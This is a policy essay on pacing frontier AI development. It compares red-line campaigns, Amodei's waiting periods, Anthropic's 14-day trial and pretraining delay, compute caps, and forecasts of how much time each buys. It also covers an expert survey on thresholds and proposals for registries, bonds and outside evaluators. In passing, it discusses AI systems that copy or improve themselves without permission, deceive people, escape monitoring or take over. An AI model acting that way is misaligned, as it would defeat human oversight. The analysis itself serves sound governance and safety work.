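One campaign tried to combine limits on AI with a fixed date. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement prohibiting certain AI behaviors and uses, and to have the limits in operation with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its examples included bans on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems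 that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission.

No such agreement was in sight in early December 2026, with less than four weeks left. Chatham House describes progress on binding international AI governance as stalled. Neither the information sharing between the United States and China nor the White House's voluntary accord with six American companies is an enforceable international limit.

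The call is a weak test of whether deadlines work, because its signatories could not bind any government to the date. They also allowed only fifteen months for countries to agree on the limits, work out how to check compliance and set up enforcement. Governments that ignore the deadline will face little beyond criticism from the people who proposed it, whereas a legislature can penalize those who miss a deadline it sets.

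## Modeling and expert judgment on joining thresholds to dates

The campaign for AI red lines set a date that nobody could enforce. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project made most of the proposals for pacing AI development, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable systems advance. These proposals combine conditions and dates in several other ways.

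### What starts each duty and what ends it

| Proposal | What starts the duty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evolving limits | A model reaches an agreed level of capability | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer finishes a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency extends the period |
| Anthropic's trial version | Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass |
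| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's own decision | January 2027 arrives, if the company is satisfied with its safety progress |
| Cap on research compute | A set date, such as January 2027 | A more lasting policy replaces it |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed the limits on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI favors perplexity as the measure, despite its faults, and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify a number for that limit, a date, a body to check compliance, or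 a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, reads it as a way of saying that there are no limits. Companies could agree on a number later, but until they do, safety teams cannot use the proposal to work out when their safeguards are due.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would start when a company finished a significantly more capable model and would last a fixed time. Until it ended, the company could not use that model to improve future models. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anyone who knows when the company finished the model can work out when the period ends. But somebody has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable, and a company that improved its models in many small steps could argue that no single step triggered the waiting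 period.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will delay it further if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This plan joins a date to a condition, though Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met.

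*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that, from January 2027, a company could devote no more than 15 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable. The company would regularly publish how it divides its computing power among research, customers and safety work, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company uses 64 percent for this purpose, so it would have to cut that share by more than three-quarters. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous a model is, but auditors would have to decide which research makes AI more capable, a category Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define.

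A percentage cap would also loosen as companies bought more chips. If the company in the example increased its total computing power by 180 percent a year, 15 percent of the total would equal its old research budget after about 17 months.

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could use several designs in turn. It could begin with a temporary pause, then require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers and to openly published safety work, for example 70 and 25 percent, and adjust those shares as it measured models' capabilities. Alternatively, it could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group's ideal was a limit on risk, judged by outside assessors, but this would take longer to prepare. The sequence starts with rules that require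 little measurement and moves to risk-based ones when assessors are ready.

### How much time the designs would buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how far the waiting periods and the pretraining delay would push back important milestones. One milestone is full automation of AI research, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. An "intelligence explosion" is a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI. The first five estimates below come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

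| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
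| 15 percent cap on research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the newest model would let a company do research at 2 times its old pace, and its current model allows 1.8 times. During a 60-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 108 days' work at the old pace instead of 120. With the new model, it could make up the missing 12 days' work in six days. The total delay grows to months because the company loses some time with every new model, and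 each late model also delays its successors.

The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect because Anthropic's other research continues. By January, the company may have found better methods to use in the postponed run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Of the measures in the table, only the compute cap comes close to providing that much time. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

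Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, used simple arithmetic instead of a model and reached a similarly low figure for the 14-day wait. If Anthropic trained six more generations of AI models before losing control of them, and no progress happened during the waits, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Assuming no progress is generous to Anthropic, and Häggström thinks six generations may be too many.

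However, the length of a delay is a poor measure of mobilization. Amodei says that postponing the pretraining run helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If so, the postponement led to useful work even though it held back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as good practice for longer ones.

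### Why the estimates are uncertain

Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so it could have less effect. Larsen and Dean describe their one-year figure as rough and say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal. The results from Gould and Bostock come from the same underlying model, so they are not independent support.

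Recent events had already differed from what that model predicted. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. METR then published its findings on Anthropic, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this had happened. METR's own estimate was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

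The forecasters tried several methods to predict when AI would fully automate AI research, and the answers ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Changing a single assumption can move a forecast even more. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that adapts the group's work, assumes that AI improves faster at choosing experiments that score well than at judging whether the results have real value. Its model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If both kinds of judgment improve equally fast, the date moves to June 2027, 20 months earlier.

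The estimate of a delay can still be accurate when the predicted date is wrong, because the error affects the simulation both with and without the wait. But the delay also depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which the forecasters had just misjudged. The comparison between measures is probably the most reliable result. Restricting most of a company's research for a year should slow the company down more than withholding its newest model for two weeks, whichever version of the simulation is right.

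### The case for pausing at a known time

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the most direct argument that a pause should have a date. It criticizes rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns, so a pause could begin at any time or never happen.

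According to Westover, a pause that is "not set to happen at a particular time" may surprise other companies and governments and leave too little time to reach an international agreement. People also have trouble believing a company that promises to stop once the situation becomes dangerous. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious by making a real sacrifice.

Westover compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Safety-based rules could also discourage companies from releasing models or running tests on which the models might behave badly. Outsiders would then know less about what the most capable models can do.

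As a stopgap, Westover proposes that the US government restrict AI research immediately. It could bar companies from using models less than six months old for this research, bar them from using any model made after January 2026, or limit the computing power they devote to the research. One version sets the limit at 10 percent of companies' spending on compute at the end of 2026. Because that amount is fixed, the limit would not rise as companies bought more chips.

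The argument about surprise is plausible for negotiations, which need time before a pause begins, but weaker as a general claim about motivation. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups contributed earlier if they did not know when the game would end, though they knew how much they had to contribute and did not have to negotiate a treaty. Westover's other points are mostly about braking too late. A date alone does not prevent that, because a legislature can choose a late one.

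### What fixed dates and caps leave out

A date or a cap applies whether or not the models are dangerous at the time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues acknowledged this in August, when they called their simpler designs imperfect proxies for lowering risk. A company under a compute cap gains nothing by switching to a safer method that is ten times less efficient. If regulators limited risk directly, the company would have a reason to switch and could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

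Some dates would have come too early. People called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause then would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would have had little to study. He sees current models as a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong.

Other dates would come too late. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. A legislature relying on this forecast might have thought that safeguards due at the end of 2027 would probably arrive in time. Three months later, Kokotajlo and the group's other forecasters all expected full automation in 2027.

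Slowing down also has drawbacks. Amodei argues that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He therefore rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but accepts a slower pace. Westover concedes that safety-based rules could cause too long a pause, delaying AI's benefits and letting an adversary get ahead. A badly chosen date or cap could do the same harm.

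How much the United States could slow down depends partly on its lead over China, which Westover puts at several months. A one-year delay might use up that lead if Chinese companies continued at full speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any such lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

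Liability could partly make up for a rule that does not depend on the actual risk. Amodei argues that companies should have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with AI legislation. A company that had finished its waiting period would still have a reason to hold back a model that looked dangerous. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but, like Amodei, does not think it is enough on its own.

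### What experts said about thresholds

The largest survey on this subject took place in September and October 2024, before most of these proposals. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of experts who advise the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

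| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Somebody should check for crossings at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Accredited third parties should verify crossings | 1.28 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
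| A company should pause if it crosses a capability threshold and lacks adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed more about who should check thresholds than about what should happen when one is crossed. One of the survey's most divisive questions was whether to use capability thresholds to decide on a pause in development, with an average response of 0.50. The average was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a set level of risk should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing the system. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk. Participants therefore wanted enforceable thresholds but hesitated to make the most important consequences automatic.

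Companies may also resist outside involvement. Private-sector participants gave an average rating of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when it crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from other participants.

The survey included no question about whether thresholds were the right tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied that thresholds were. It therefore cannot show whether the experts would have preferred dated rules. Only 116 people finished it, and some may have changed their minds since, especially after the incidents of 2026.

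### Sharing response plans in advance

Mengesha's proposed registry of if-then plans would let companies, cloud providers and governments coordinate without agreeing on a date. Each party would also explain how it would reach its decisions. Sharing triggers alone is not enough, because a cloud provider that knows an AI company's threshold may still not know whether the company will shut a model down, restrict it or ask for help. Without such plans, the parties might not have their most important conversations until a crisis.

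The registry would also reward good plans, for example with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Mengesha thinks a basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. One country or a few companies could start it without waiting for a global agreement.

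Mengesha supports the idea with Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments, attributing the collapse in cooperation to players' uncertainty about what others would do. That explains only part of the collapse, because enough uncertainty about the threshold gives each party a reason to hold back whatever the others do. Players in the experiments told one another their plans, yet most of those facing the widest range of possible thresholds gave less than they had pledged. Sharing plans should therefore help parties that want to act if others do, but it will do little to sway those that would rather leave the work to others.

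The bonds in Mengesha's proposal would give reluctant parties a reason to act if they are large enough. If a pause would cost a company $2 billion and the company sees a 50 percent chance of losing its bond for failing to pause, the bond would have to exceed $4 billion. A smaller bond might still motivate less expensive steps, such as reporting a crossing or starting work on a safeguard. Mengesha also recognizes that organizations may file plans they do not intend to carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

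### Giving a threshold some properties of a date

A safety margin gives people notice before a threshold is reached, but a margin measured in test scores or computing power gives less time when progress speeds up. The proposed waiting periods avoid this problem because they are set in days. If companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, people would have nine months to examine each model before it could influence its successors, however fast the field was moving. During those nine months, though, thieves could still steal the model or customers could misuse it. A margin of 60 to 90 days is also too short for a safeguard that takes a year to build.

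A default date could deal with inconclusive tests. Suppose a law made strong security compulsory on 1 July 2028, or earlier if an outside body found that a developer's model had crossed a threshold. The developer could avoid the July duty only if the body found that its models were still below the threshold. A developer can carry on under an ordinary threshold if the evidence is unclear, but under this law it would still have the duty, and so a reason to pay for better tests. Anthropic's pretraining delay has the opposite default, because the run will begin in January unless the company decides that its safety progress is too slow.

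Legislators could choose the default date from a forecast without waiting for experts to agree on the most likely year. If forecasters see a 10 percent chance that the threshold will be crossed by July 2028 and the security takes 18 months to build, developers that start by January 2027 have roughly a 10 percent chance of being late. The main weakness is that legislators may postpone the date if many developers are unprepared in June 2028, as EU legislators did with the AI Act. They could make postponement harder by exempting only individual developers that the outside body has found to be below the threshold.

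Scheduled reviews are easier to introduce, and the experts in the 2024 survey strongly supported regular checks. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed greatly in less than three months, so a government with annual reviews could have relied on the old forecast for most of a year. Quarterly reviews would limit that delay to about three months, but they would cost more and could repeatedly change the plan while engineers were carrying it out. Reviews are also more useful if they have set consequences. In the August proposal, for example, the government would use capability measurements to adjust how much computing power companies had to devote to safety.

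Funds set aside in advance remove the need to find money after a warning, which helped aid agencies act before floods. In September, Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 473* a RAND paper that recommends something similar for the United States. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, the paper recommends that the government keep its options open by spending now, including on safety research, tools for verifying agreements and plans for responding to crises. For safeguards that take a long time to build, spending early is better than holding money until a model crosses a threshold, because even a billion dollars released on the day of the crossing cannot replace 18 months of engineering. A reserve is more useful for work that staff can finish quickly, such as hiring outside experts to investigate an incident or renting computing power for extra monitoring.

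If an outside body declared that a capability threshold had been crossed, the public would know that the duty had begun, as it automatically does with a date. This would also take the decision away from a company that stands to lose money. Amodei cites banking supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. But supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank saw problems years before it failed and were slow to act on them, so access alone is not enough. The body would also need a deadline for reaching its finding and the power to publish it without the company's consent.

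Some of the body's decisions would be debatable. Westover fears that auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that rules based on judgments of risk are vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Lifland still thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. The law could limit the body's discretion by letting it decide only whether a threshold has been crossed and fixing in advance what follows. For example, the body's announcement could start a 90-day wait, so that every company, supplier and government would know from that day when the wait would end.
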